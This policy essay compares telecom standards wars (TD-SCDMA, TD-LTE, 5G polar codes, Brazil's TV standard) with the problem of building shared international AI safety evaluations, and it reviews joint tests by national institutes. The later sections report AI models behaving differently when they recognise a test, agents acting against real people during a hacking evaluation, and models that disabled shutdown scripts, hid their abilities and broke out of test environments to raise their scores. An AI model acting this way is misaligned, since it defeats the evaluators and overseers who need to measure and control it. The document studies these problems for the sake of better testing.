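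In *The Rise of China in Technology Standards*, a report for a commission of the US Congress, Breznitz and Murphree (2013) call China's home-grown standards commercial failures. They estimate that TD-SCDMA delayed 3G in China by eight years, and one of their interviewees said that even officials who had promoted it now considered it a huge waste. Breznitz and Murphree still argue that such standards are worth developing even if nobody buys them, because having them pressures foreign patent holders to charge less.

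### Did TD-SCDMA lower royalties?

Breznitz and Murphree describe a cycle in which the Chinese government announces a rival standard, the owners of the foreign one cut their royalties for Chinese manufacturers, and the saving encourages the government to do it again. Their best example is the DVD player. After China promoted its own disc format, EVD, the main patent holders reduced their combined royalties from more than $20 a player to $13.80 in 2004. The timing fits, but manufacturers' margins had fallen to about a dollar a player by then, so patent holders might have had to cut royalties anyway.

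On 3G, they write that after China developed TD-SCDMA, nine companies in the WCDMA camp capped their royalties for Chinese firms at under 5 per cent of the sale price, far below what others paid. The record does not support the part about China. In May, Nokia (2002) proposed a 5 per cent ceiling for every manufacturer. In November, NTT DoCoMo, Ericsson, Nokia and Siemens announced a similar arrangement, and five Japanese companies said they were willing to co-operate, for a total of nine companies. Wireless Watch Japan's *Essential Patent Holders of 3G W-CDMA Reach Agreement* (2002) reproduces the statement, which offers a benchmark for the whole industry and no special rate for Chinese firms.

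One sentence in the announcement does support their case, a Nokia executive's remark that "recent developments in China" suggested a total rate below 5 per cent. The announcement came a week after the TD-SCDMA alliance was formed, so the Chinese standard may have influenced the negotiations. But the companies also had an obvious motive of their own, to persuade operators everywhere that WCDMA was affordable.

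The ceiling also excluded Qualcomm, whose rate was 5 to 6 per cent at the time, according to InternetNews' *Wireless Giants Set W-CDMA Royalty Rates*. Breznitz and Murphree say that Huawei used the threat of TD-SCDMA to negotiate a lower rate from Qualcomm. But China had already won a discount by offering access to its customers. Qualcomm (2000) announced a framework for licensing Chinese manufacturers in February of that year, and it had made concessions on royalties in return for chip orders from the CDMA network that Unicom planned.

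Manufacturers also did not avoid Qualcomm's fees by building to the Chinese standard, because foreign companies owned much of the technology in it. Estimates of the Chinese share of the patents range from 7 per cent to over 50 per cent, and Breznitz and Murphree put Datang's share at 9 per cent and Nokia's at 32 per cent. The Chinese phone makers Gionee and CK Telecom took Qualcomm licences covering TD-SCDMA phones in 2009 and 2010, and Qualcomm charged them its "standard worldwide rates".

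Qualcomm's royalty rates came down in 2015, after an antitrust investigation by the NDRC, China's main economic planning agency. Its *Decision of administrative penalty* (2015) found the royalties unfairly high. It also found that the widely used mobile standards were not realistic substitutes for one another, which weighs against the theory that TD-SCDMA had given manufacturers an alternative. The agency had an interest in this second finding, because it helped establish that Qualcomm dominated the market.

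Under the settlement, Qualcomm paid a fine of 6.1 billion yuan and agreed to calculate royalties for phones used in China on 65 per cent of the selling price (Qualcomm, 2015). The rate was 5 per cent for 3G phones and 3.5 per cent for 4G phones without CDMA or WCDMA. When it licensed the manufacturer Hisense, Qualcomm (2016) explained that the lower rate covered phones that combined GSM, TD-SCDMA and the time-division form of 4G. On a 1,000-yuan phone, the royalty was therefore 32.50 yuan with WCDMA and 22.75 yuan without it.

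TD-SCDMA had some value here, because it let a manufacturer offer 3G on China Mobile's network and still pay the lower rate. The saving was just under 10 yuan on such a phone. It came six years after the licence and required a competition authority with the power to fine Qualcomm.

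## Writing a standard with foreign partners: TD-LTE, 5G coding and Brazilian television

TD-SCDMA was a complete and separate standard, so a foreign operator had to adopt all of it or none. For 4G, China's time-division method went into LTE (Long-Term Evolution), the standard that the rest of the industry was writing through 3GPP. LTE has a frequency-division mode, which uses paired channels as WCDMA did, and a time-division mode, usually called TD-LTE, which uses a single channel as TD-SCDMA did.

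### One standard with two modes

The two modes share a transmission method, a set of error-correcting codes and almost all their software. They differ mainly in when each side transmits. TD-LTE kept only a small part of the Chinese design, TD-SCDMA. It reused the layout of the pause between receiving and sending, which helped operators run the two systems side by side, but dropped the code-division technique that gave TD-SCDMA part of its name.

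In return, TD-LTE got the chips that TD-SCDMA had lacked. A company that has designed a modem for one mode of LTE can add the other at little cost and sell the same chip to both kinds of operator. At that cost, a sponsor has almost no need to subsidise phones. Marukawa (2014), in *Diminishing Returns to High-Tech Standards Wars*, describes the "quintuple-mode" phones on China Mobile's 4G network, which also worked on ordinary LTE, WCDMA, TD-SCDMA and GSM. Customers could therefore leave the area covered by TD-LTE without losing service. Apple, which had not made an iPhone for China Mobile's 3G network, launched one for the operator.

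Foreign operators used TD-LTE too. Marukawa counted 23 operators in 18 countries by October 2013. GSA, the trade association of mobile suppliers, counted 78 in 46 countries in July 2016 (*LTE TDD (TD-LTE) global status*, 2016) and 105 networks in 57 countries in February 2018 (*LTE-TDD (TD-LTE) Global Status*, 2018). Mainland China had three operators, so about 100 of those networks were elsewhere. Time-division remained the smaller of LTE's two modes. In April 2020, GSA (2020) listed 780 operators with LTE networks, of which 235 held licences for time-division spectrum and 163 were using it or building networks on it.

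TD-LTE's success depends on whether it is counted as a rival to LTE or as part of the same standard. Marukawa treats it as a rival, and by that measure it was losing in 2013, with 23 operators to LTE's 260. Morris (2019), in *Huawei Has Billions Riding on Claim to Be 5G Patents Powerhouse*, also lists it with TD-SCDMA among China's failed attempts to set a global standard. But a report carried by 3GPP (2013) described the two as modes of a single standard and noted a growing trend to combine them. By 2016, 23 of the 78 TD-LTE operators ran both. SoftBank in Japan used a compatible variant of TD-LTE alongside ordinary LTE to spread its traffic. Operators with unpaired spectrum chose the time-division mode because it suited the frequencies they held, and they would have needed something like it whatever China had done.

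The Chinese government still subsidised TD-LTE research and favoured the mode in licensing. Marukawa found this puzzling, since there is little to gain from winning a standards war when phones work on every network. One gain was expertise in time-division technology, which Morris traces to the years China spent on TD-SCDMA and TD-LTE. This supports the claim that TD-SCDMA was useful, though expensive, training. The expertise became more valuable with 5G, because most of its new mid-range spectrum is unpaired.

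### Polar codes and the 5G compromise

Radio transmission corrupts some bits. A *channel code* adds redundant bits so that the receiver can correct the errors. 5G needed codes for two channels. The data channel carries users' traffic, often in large blocks, and the control channel carries short instructions, such as when a phone may transmit.

3GPP had three main candidates for 5G coding in 2016. Qualcomm led the supporters of LDPC (low-density parity-check) codes, which are about 50 years old and whose basic patents have expired, according to ABI Research. LG and NEC led those who wanted to keep 4G's turbo codes. Huawei led the supporters of polar codes, which the Turkish professor Erdal Arıkan invented. Morris reports that Arıkan had approached other patent firms before selling the technology to Huawei.

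The companies settled the matter over three meetings:

- **Gothenburg, August.** Many Chinese companies, including ZTE, Xiaomi, Vivo and Oppo, signed a proposal to use LDPC for data. Huawei's proposal to use polar codes for control already had Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone, the Taiwanese chip maker MediaTek and the American firm InterDigital behind it.
- **Lisbon, October.** About 30 organisations signed for LDPC alone. A similar number, including most of the Chinese companies, Deutsche Telekom and the Canadian operators Bell and Telus, signed for LDPC on large blocks and polar codes on small ones. Five Indian organisations signed both. At about three in the morning the meeting agreed on LDPC for large blocks of data and left the small ones open.
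- **Reno, November.** LDPC took the small data blocks as well, and polar codes took the control channel.

Signals Research Group's *The Politics of 5G Standardization* (2016), by analysts who attended the Reno meeting, calls the result "an agreement of sorts". TechNode (2018) describes rounds of voting, but ITIF's *Mapping the International 5G Standards Landscape and How It Impacts U.S. Strategy* (2021) finds that 3GPP holds few formal votes on technical questions. Companies mostly show their strength by signing rival proposals. The 71 per cent needed to win a formal vote still affects the bargaining, because any group with more than 29 per cent can block a proposal. Neither of the large camps in Lisbon came near 71 per cent by signatures. CircleID (2018) repeats a Chinese estimate that Chinese companies held a little over 23 per cent of the votes, which would not have been enough even to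 block a proposal, so Huawei needed foreign allies.

The compromise gave Qualcomm and its allies the channel that carries most of the traffic, and gave Huawei a place in every 5G phone for polar codes, a technology in which it held important patents. This was the first use of polar codes in any standard, according to *Design of Polar Codes in 5G New Radio* (2018). Someone close to the talks told Morris that the split was a "Solomon-like decision", but it was less artificial than that suggests, since 4G had also used one code for data and another for control. By June 2017, Qualcomm had built polar coding into its own 5G prototype (Qualcomm, 2017).

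IPWatchdog's *Integrity, Quality and Secure IP Rights Are Standard-Essential* (2019), a hostile account of the decision, says that China had lined up the votes of Chinese companies and their allies. The best evidence for this is that Lenovo backed LDPC in Lisbon and polar codes in Reno. When Chinese internet users accused the company of treason in 2018 over the Lisbon choice, its founder, Liu Chuanzhi, published a defence. According to Caixin Global's *Patriotic Storm Trips Up Lenovo* (2018), he said Lenovo had switched to serve its own interests and the development of national industry. Liu also admitted that Lenovo had done very little technical work on polar codes.

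Other evidence suggests that technical judgement influenced the choice of polar codes. A Lenovo vice president, quoted in China Policy's *global 5G standards*, said that the debates were mainly technical and that many Chinese firms had also preferred LDPC at first. Nokia and Ericsson both signed proposals against Huawei's in 2016, although CircleID claims that they do not dare oppose Chinese operators, their largest customers. Polar codes also suit short messages. *Parity-Check Polar Coding for 5G and Beyond* (2018) reports gains of up to 1 decibel over LDPC and turbo codes on blocks of under 1,000 bits, which means the same error rate with up to about a fifth less power. *A Golden Decade of Polar Codes* (2023) quotes an engineering software guide that names this kind of advantage as a major factor in 3GPP's choice.

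The sceptics' later behaviour is more telling. In Lisbon, Ericsson, Orange, LG, NEC and Sony had co-signed AccelerComm's *WF on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (2016), which warned of "significant risk" in polar codes because nobody had yet built a commercial product with them. The plan for 3GPP's study of 6G nevertheless named LDPC and polar codes as the baseline, according to a 3GPP working paper. Ericsson's *6G standardization timeline, key milestones, and RAN decisions* reports that the partnership agreed in June 2026 to reuse the 5G codes largely unchanged. RCR Wireless (2026) reports the same split, with LDPC for data and polar codes for control. Reuse saves chip makers the cost of a new design, so it does not prove that the 2016 choice was the best, but it does show that the companies that lost in 2016 could accept it. The main extension agreed so far is to LDPC, according to *6G as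 It Is Actually Being Built* (2026).

### Japan's television standard in Brazil

Japan's digital television standard, ISDB-T, spread through South America after Brazil insisted on changing it. Countries moving to digital television in the early 2000s could choose between ISDB-T, the American ATSC and the European DVB. Brazilian tests in 1999 and 2000 favoured ISDB-T, but President Lula's government considered developing its own standard, partly to revive the country's electronics industry.

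In June 2006 Brazil settled on a hybrid called SBTVD. It kept the Japanese transmission system, adopted MPEG-4, a newer video compression method than Japan's, and added Ginga, Brazilian software for interactive programmes. García Leiva (2011), in *International policy preferences, technological standard-setting and digital television*, attributes the choice partly to Japanese promises of investment. The main broadcaster, Rede Globo, also supported the system because it let broadcasters reach mobile devices without going through telecoms companies. Transmissions began in December 2007.

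Brazil then acted more like a co-owner of the standard than a customer, writing and promoting it. This role did not extend to the Japanese companies' patents. A Brazilian forum of more than 80 companies, open to firms of any nationality, writes the specifications. When Ecuador chose its standard in March 2010, Panorama Audiovisual (2010) described a fight between Europeans, Americans and Brazilians, even though the underlying technology was Japanese.

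Peru adopted the Japanese-Brazilian system in April 2009. Argentina and Chile had done the same by September, and Venezuela did so in October. Bolivia joined in July 2010, and Paraguay, Costa Rica and Nicaragua by the end of that year. Uruguay had chosen the European standard, DVB, in 2007 but dropped it in December 2010, a decision that President José Mujica called geopolitical. Of the ten Spanish- and Portuguese-speaking countries of South America, only Colombia stayed with DVB.

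Technical merit explains little of this. *Selection of standards for digital television* (Angulo, Calzada and Estruch, 2011) finds that the systems' technical features mattered only in the early years, and that later choices reflected industrial aims, economies of scale, and political and commercial ties with neighbours. A critic quoted in TV Technology's *Latin America Goes its Own Way on DTV* called the Brazilian version "very expensive" and thought its purpose was to let Brazil export technology. The changes were also a disadvantage for Japan, because they made the Brazilian version incompatible with the one used there.

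### What partners have to defend

The foreign partners in these cases had their own reasons to want the standard to succeed. A partner who can change the text can remove what it objects to, one with patents in the standard earns money when others adopt it, and one that makes the equipment gains customers. WAPI's sponsors offered foreign chip makers none of these benefits in 2003, and it was the IEEE that proposed combining the designs. Co-authors of an AI safety test could change its text, but they could expect little income from patents or equipment.

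Earlier mobile standards followed the same pattern. Marukawa describes how 26 European countries committed to GSM from the start, and by 2002 operators in 174 countries and regions had adopted it. Japan's government held seminars to persuade Asian operators that its PDC standard used spectrum more efficiently, but no foreign operator adopted it. Japanese firms that then tried to sell GSM phones paid licence fees of 6 to 10 per cent of the price, because they had taken no part in writing the standard. South Korea instead helped Qualcomm develop its CDMA technology and required domestic operators to use it, and Korean manufacturers became major phone exporters. For 3G, Japan's largest operator joined Nokia and Ericsson to propose WCDMA.

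Stronger technology and a bigger industry could also explain much of this. Chinese companies filed 116 of 2,693 European patents in telecoms and connectivity in 2008, and 1,478 of 3,717 in 2017, according to figures that Morris cites. Huawei was a much stronger sponsor in 2016 than Datang had been in 2000. This explanation is largely right for 5G coding, because Huawei won only the channel where its code performed best. But without a forum that could divide the standard between two codes, Huawei's code might have been rejected for short messages, where it was better, as well as for long ones, where it was worse.

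Japan's experience does not fit the objection well. In 1990, shortly before PDC failed, Japan had three of the world's top five handset makers. By 2004 its largest handset maker had 2.3 per cent of the world market, yet most of South America later adopted Japan's television standard. Industrial and political weight did matter there, but much of it came from Brazil, whose size and influence over its neighbours supplied what Japan lacked.

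The Chinese government backed TD-SCDMA at least as strongly as TD-LTE, and China Mobile was the main operator for both. But most of TD-SCDMA's foreign partners, such as Siemens and Nokia, had larger businesses in the rival standards, so they lost little when TD-SCDMA stayed in China. LTE suppliers could sell to China Mobile without backing a competitor to their own main product.

Customers also moved faster. China Mobile took 14 quarters to move 10 per cent of its 2G connections to TD-SCDMA, and GSMA Intelligence expected the same shift to 4G to take about half as long. Some of the difference comes from better timing, after the long wait for TD-SCDMA, and from cheaper chips, since phones that worked on five kinds of network were common by 2013.

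## What a shared AI safety evaluation would have to specify

A laboratory can check whether a phone follows the LTE specification, and a second laboratory will normally reach the same verdict. AI evaluations are not yet this consistent, because scores depend on many choices by the testers as well as the model's ability. Two countries could make those choices differently, in good faith, and disagree about whether the same model is dangerous. A shared evaluation would have to specify the harm to test for, the tasks, the methods for eliciting the model's abilities, the scoring, the threshold and the contents of the report.

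Governments have begun to work on this through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a group of public bodies from nine countries and the European Union. *Best Practice* (2026), the first guidance NAAIMES agreed on, covers language model tests that software can score. It leaves out much of what matters most for frontier AI, including attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a human attacker, and the special problems of AI agents, which use tools and act over many steps.

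### The harm and the tasks

Most governments worry about hacking, but "can the model hack?" is too vague to test. One country could ask whether a model can break into a network unaided, which requires an isolated network and a model equipped with hacking tools. Another could ask whether the model turns a novice into a capable criminal, which requires an experiment comparing people who have the model with people who have only a search engine. The same model could score high on one test and low on the other. NAAIMES therefore advises testers to define what they are measuring, and what they are leaving out, before they start.

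The choice also depends on a *risk model*, a theory of how the ability being measured could cause harm. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that the network had not settled whether evaluations need one. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) finds no agreement on how to build one. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for "state of the art" methods but does not define them. Nuclear engineers can estimate the risk from a reactor because they can list most of the ways it might fail, but nobody can yet make such a list for a general-purpose AI system.

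National law changes what counts as harm. In a joint test by the network's institutes, one prompt checked whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian testers pointed out that the prompt was invalid in Canada, where Eliot's copyright had expired in 2016 (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*).

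Countries could also disagree about what to test. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) notes that people use applications built on models, while most research evaluates the models themselves. An application may have filters that block a request the bare model would answer. A regulator concerned with ordinary customers would test the application, and one concerned with stolen or openly published models would test the bare model.

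A shared evaluation must also specify its tasks. Testers can write their own or use a public *benchmark*, a ready-made set of questions or exercises. The tasks should be neither so easy that every strong model gets nearly full marks nor so hard that every model gets nearly none. Some tasks are ambiguous even when everyone agrees on the harm. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes testers who could not agree whether an agent leaks personal data by sending it to a doctor without anonymising it.

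### Elicitation and scoring

A model's score depends heavily on how hard the testers try. They choose the instructions, the tools, the number of attempts, how long the model may reason before it answers, and whether to switch off the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests. The company that runs the model also affects the score, since some providers save money by running a compressed version that performs worse.

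NAAIMES describes a conflict between comparing models fairly and measuring their full ability. Giving every model the same instructions makes the comparison fair, but a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. Tailoring the instructions to each model gives a better estimate of its full ability, but the result then depends on the testers' skill and budget. A country that wanted its own company's model to look harmless could tailor the instructions badly, and outsiders would find it hard to distinguish this from incompetence.

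Testers will also inflate the score if they adjust their instructions until the model does well on a set of tasks and then report its results on those same tasks. NAAIMES recommends setting aside a few tasks for exploration, using 70 to 80 per cent for tuning, and keeping the remaining 20 to 30 per cent unseen until the final run.

Some answers are easy to score. Many hacking exercises hide a secret string of text in the target computer, and an agent succeeds if it finds the string. For open-ended answers, testers usually ask another AI model to act as judge, and these judges make mistakes. Vij and colleagues found that a common mistake was accepting an answer that began with a warning but then gave the harmful information. Seah and colleagues report cases in which an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. Human scorers counted this as a failure because the agent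 had partly complied, but some AI judges counted it as a pass.

### A threshold under two protocols

Suppose a model attempts 100 hacking tasks once each and solves 12. A different set of 100 similar tasks would probably give a slightly different score, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 7 to 20 per cent. If the rules require extra safeguards at 20 per cent, a country that goes by the 12 per cent score would not require them.

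A second country gives the same model ten attempts at each task and counts the task as solved if any attempt succeeds, a measure called *pass@10*. If the tasks are equally hard and the attempts are independent, the model fails a single attempt with probability 0.88 and all ten with probability 0.88¹⁰, or about 0.28. It therefore solves about 72 per cent of the tasks, far above the threshold. Two attempts would have been enough to exceed it, because 1 − 0.88² is about 23 per cent.

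Real tasks are not equally hard, and the effect of extra attempts depends on how the difficulty varies. Three models that each average 12 per cent on a single attempt could end up far apart after ten:

| The model's chance of solving each task | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 12% on all 100 tasks | 12% | 72% |
| 30% on 40 tasks, none on the other 60 | 12% | 39% |
| Certain on 12 tasks, none on the other 88 | 12% | 12% |

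Seah and colleagues gave two models ten attempts at each of 79 hacking exercises, and their results suggest that real models fall between the extremes. One model solved 45 of the exercises on some attempts but not others, and the other model did so on 39.

The right protocol depends on the attacker. For a criminal who can try a break-in ten times and see which attempt worked, the relevant figure is the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds, while for a spy whom one failure would expose, it is the chance of success on a single attempt. An agreement that specifies only "a 20 per cent success rate" leaves each country free to assume either. The choice of statistical formula can also matter when a result is close to the threshold. A cautious regulator might act whenever the confidence interval reaches 20 per cent, but for 12 successes in 100, one standard formula puts the top of the interval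 at 19.8 per cent and another puts it at 20.02.

Countries could agree on the protocol and the threshold and still disagree about what should happen when a model reaches it. Jackson and colleagues trace the idea of AI "red lines" to treaties that ban chemical weapons and landmines outright. A government that treats the threshold as a red line would halt the model, while another would ask for better safeguards.

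### The report

A reader who saw only "12 per cent" from one country and "72 per cent" from the other would assume that someone had made a mistake. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published for the network by Canada's industry ministry (ISED), lists what a report should include to prevent this: the test's purpose and method, the model's exact version and settings, the uncertainty of the result, and any conflict of interest. For example, if a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the report should give the range of 74 to 89 per cent, so that readers can see that a second model scoring 87 is not clearly better.

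The network has not agreed on how closely reports should follow a common template or, according to UK AISI, on how much testers should disclose. The network's 2026 guidance does not cover how to interpret results, so a country can follow all of it and still draw its own conclusion about whether a model is safe.

### What the joint tests found

The network's members have tested models together since October 2024, mainly to compare their methods. *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Singapore AISI, 2024) describes the pilot, in which American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B on public benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model scored 89.9 per cent in Singapore's test, 94.8 in the British test and 96.4 in the American one. The institutes exchanged code and transcripts and traced the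 differences to how their software picked out the model's final answer and to the limit on how much the model could write. After they corrected these, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer, the three institutes deliberately gave the model different instructions. It scored 73.3 in the British test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 82.7 in the American one. The American team had told the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time refining the instructions. The British and American institutes reported margins of error of 0.4 and 0.3 points, so the gap between their scores was more than 20 times either margin. Margins of error account for chance but not for differences in set-up.

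The second exercise tested safeguards in ten languages, including English, French, Telugu and Kiswahili. Vij and colleagues tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. Human scorers judged 85 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 74 per cent of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, though on privacy they were weakest in English. The AI judge disagreed with human scorers on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers, 15.0 per cent of the Telugu ones and 10.6 per cent of the Mandarin ones. A country that relied on the AI judge alone could easily have misjudged how safe a model was in its own language.

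In the third exercise, Seah and colleagues measured how often two AI agents behaved safely in tasks involving fraud or sensitive information. Across nine languages, one averaged about 46 per cent and the other 23 per cent. The two AI judges disagreed with humans more often than in the earlier exercise, on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks for one judge and 23 to 41 per cent for the other, depending on the language. Each model attempted only 156 tasks per language, once each, so the ranges are more informative than any single figure.

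In the hacking part of the same exercise, the British, Australian and EU testers started from a common set-up and changed one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect. Both models did far worse on Cybench, which has 40 professional-level exercises, than on Intercode, which has 79 exercises. Rewording the agents' instructions or removing a tool made no significant difference. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process barely helped, and making its choices more random hurt only one of the two models.

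These results seem to conflict with the pilot's lesson, which UK AISI repeats in its summary of the third exercise, that "small methodological changes can have a large impact". The likely explanation is that the hacking testers used largely the same software. The institutes in South Korea and Singapore did not, when they tested whether agents leak sensitive data during routine office work. They agreed on 11 scenarios and three models and ran each scenario ten times per model, but each built its own testing environment. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) gives the results:

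| Measure | Singapore's runs | South Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|
| Model A fully correct and fully safe | 39.4% | 8.2% |
| Model B fully correct and fully safe | 13.6% | 2.9% |
| Model C fully correct and fully safe | 2.1% | 0% |
| Share of safety conditions that Model A met | 84.1% | 79.4% |

The institutes attribute the gap to differences in set-up and in the software around the model. Both ranked the three models in the same order, so an agreement that only compared models would have worked despite these differences, but a rule with a fixed threshold might not have. With a threshold of 20 per cent on the strictest measure, Model A would have passed in Singapore and failed in South Korea. The two institutes were only five points apart on the share of safety conditions met.

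A model can also look safe because it lacks ability. In South Korea's runs, Model C failed to carry out the task so often that 82 per cent of the safety conditions never applied to it. An agent that fails to send an email, for example, cannot leak information in it. The institutes therefore recorded these conditions as not applicable. If a country had counted them as passes, the weakest model would have looked the safest.

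### Why a test is not like a radio standard

A safety test has none of the network effects that worked against TD-SCDMA. A model works equally well whether or not a rival's model took the same test, so a developer gains nothing directly when others adopt the test. A shared test benefits people who compare results, and it benefits developers only if governments accept one another's tests. An AI test therefore never becomes so popular that it is hard to refuse, and countries could keep using different tests indefinitely, as American and European regulators did with crash-test dummies.

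Tests also go out of date faster than technical specifications. A base station built to a ten-year-old specification still carries calls, but a test stops being useful once models get nearly everything right. The institutes in the 2024 pilot knew that two of their three benchmarks had probably reached that point and used them only to practise working together. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a July meeting of researchers, reports that models have overtaken the experts who grade some benchmarks. It also reports that testers run some evaluations with a fraction of the computing power available in real use, which would make a model look weaker than it is.

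*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that audit findings may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers change the model and the software around it. It proposes that each finding include the conditions under which it holds and lapse when those conditions change.

Testing conditions also change. In August 2026 the British institute reported that agents with internet access had acted against real people during a hacking evaluation. It paused its riskiest hacking tests, restricted internet access, added live monitoring, and resumed most of its evaluations around the start of October, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). An agent with less internet access has fewer ways to solve a task, so scores from before and after the change may not be comparable.

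The ballot that rejected WAPI closed 20 months after China first applied to ISO. An AI safety evaluation that spent that long in committee would arrive too late for the models it was meant to test. A shared standard could specify the parts that change slowly, such as definitions, scoring rules and the form of the report, and leave a standing group to replace the test tasks. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) envisions a similar order of work, in which developers and institutes first establish good practice that could later inform formal standards.

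A model may also behave differently because it detects signs that it is being tested. In the third joint exercise, one agent created a false identity as instructed and added that people should use "such simulations" responsibly. Among the English-language runs, Seah and colleagues found at least two such cases for one model and five for the other. Obvious clues included email addresses such as bob@example.com, so South Korea and Singapore replaced them with realistic ones in their later test. NAAIMES advises testers to report any sign that a model has recognised the evaluation, but warns that a model may recognise one without mentioning it, and that researchers do not yet know how to measure this.

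Car regulators faced a version of the problem with Volkswagen, which sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. American regulators made this public in 2015. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software deliberately, so investigators could look for it in the code. An AI model can learn in training to detect tests and behave differently during them without anyone intending it, and no line of code would reveal it.

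### Published or hidden questions

Cryptographers build trust in a cipher by publishing it for others to attack. Outsiders also need to inspect the questions in a safety test, but its designers cannot publish them because the questions have to stay secret.

Published questions end up in the training data of later models. Test designers sometimes insert a *canary string*, a unique marker that helps others detect the leak, but ISED notes that keeping any public text out of training data is difficult. Developers can also use published questions to generate thousands of similar ones for training. ISED concludes that testers would have to withhold a large proportion of the questions, though experts disagree about how large.

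Publishing the questions used to test for dangerous abilities can distort the score in either direction. A model that has seen the answers will look more dangerous than it is. A developer that wants a low score can train its model to refuse the published questions, and the model will look safer while remaining just as capable of helping with a differently worded request.

Some test materials are also dangerous. A good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon needs correct answers, which would be useful to a terrorist. A list of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards would help people misuse that model.

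If the questions stay secret, other countries have to trust whoever keeps them. In July 2026, NIST launched a platform that grades models on data available nowhere else (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The next month, the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of American models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The administration later refused to give key documents about the framework to the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for them, despite an agreement reached in September (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

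The refusal may have had good security reasons, but a foreign government would have even less information than an American campaign group. It would have to ask whether the keeper had chosen tasks that favored its own companies, warned them in advance or misreported the scores. Foreign officials who remember Dual EC would be slow to accept American assurances about a part they could not see, and American officials would be just as slow to accept Chinese ones.

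### Possible remedies

Countries could share the method and keep their questions private. They would agree on the definition of the harm, the number of attempts, the scoring rules and the form of the report, and each would write its own tasks to that specification. ISED suggests that testers who cannot release a set of questions explain how they built and checked it, and perhaps publish artificial examples. This division also suits the United States and China. Singer (2026) proposes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the two governments discuss how to organise teams that probe models for weaknesses, but not reveal the prompts that extract sensitive data or the specialist biological knowledge behind their tests.

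The main difficulty is making separate sets of questions equally hard. Even if two sets of 100 were perfectly matched, a model that solves 12 per cent of such tasks could score up to 9 points apart on them by chance. Countries could run both sets on the same openly available models and adjust for the difference, but they would have to repeat this as models improved. Private questions may also be exposed, because testers have to send them to the developer's computers if the model runs only there. The developer can then read them unless it agrees to controls that testers can verify.

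The organization that keeps the test questions could at least prove that it had not changed them. It would publish a SHA-256 hash of the question file before testing began, then release the file once the questions were out of date so that anyone could check that the hash matched. This would not show that the questions were good, and the organization could never release the most dangerous ones.

Another option is a custodian that both sides trust. ISED suggests that impartial third parties, including the network's own institutes, could keep the secret questions and run the tests. Brundage and colleagues describe how private auditors could see confidential material at a company's offices under strict agreements and publish only their conclusions, much as financial auditors do. They define four levels of assurance, the highest of which could rule out serious deception by the company, but they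 say the top two are not feasible yet. A custodian would also need money and expert staff, which mostly come from the countries and companies it would be judging. The United States belongs to the network and China does not, so Beijing would be unlikely to regard one of the network's institutes as neutral. A single store of dangerous questions would also be an obvious target for thieves.

Each side could instead run its own tests on the same model. The American and British institutes did this with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 and described the tests as "separate but complementary", according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). Neither side would then have to trust the other's questions, and agreement between independent tests is good evidence. There is a little evidence of this kind from China and the United States. Singer reports that Shanghai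 AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, has its own evaluations for extreme risks, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said their results were similar to his company's.

Anyone can test a model that its developer has released for download, but testing other models would require access that companies may refuse to give a rival government. Disagreements over results would also be hard to resolve. South Korea and Singapore co-operated closely and still got scores that differed by a factor of almost five. The institutes in the 2024 pilot found their errors by exchanging code and transcripts. Rival governments could do the same with harmless practice tasks, which would expose many faults in the software, but sharing a transcript of a dangerous task would reveal the question.

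## National proposals for AI safety standards

While the institutes in the international network compare their methods, China, Singapore and the United States have each produced work that other countries could copy. Chinese bodies have mainly written catalogues of risks and countermeasures, Singapore has proposed a testing standard, and the American testing centre has published scores for Chinese models. Only one of these efforts, a framework from a Shanghai laboratory, links a defined harm to a test, a threshold and a consequence.

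### China's governance framework

TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, published its first *AI Safety Governance Framework* in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls TC260 China's most influential AI standards body. Version 2.0, released in September 2025, graded AI systems by their level of intelligence and scale of use, named loss of human control as a risk, and prescribed emergency cut-offs under human authority, according to Compliance Week. TC260 issued version 3.0 on 14 September 2026.

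TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) sorts risks into three classes: flaws in the technology itself, harm from its use or misuse, and wider effects on society, including escape from human control. It has separate entries for agents and robots. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in Hangzhou Net's *News 1+1: AI Safety Governance Upgraded Again* (2026), said that agents' actions online can now affect the physical world.

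British and American testers would recognize much of the list. TC260 describes models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, models that hid their abilities after noticing an evaluation, and models that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to raise their scores. It also warns that outsiders can hardly audit a closed model's safeguards, and that users can strip the safeguards from an open model, whose developer cannot then repair every copy.

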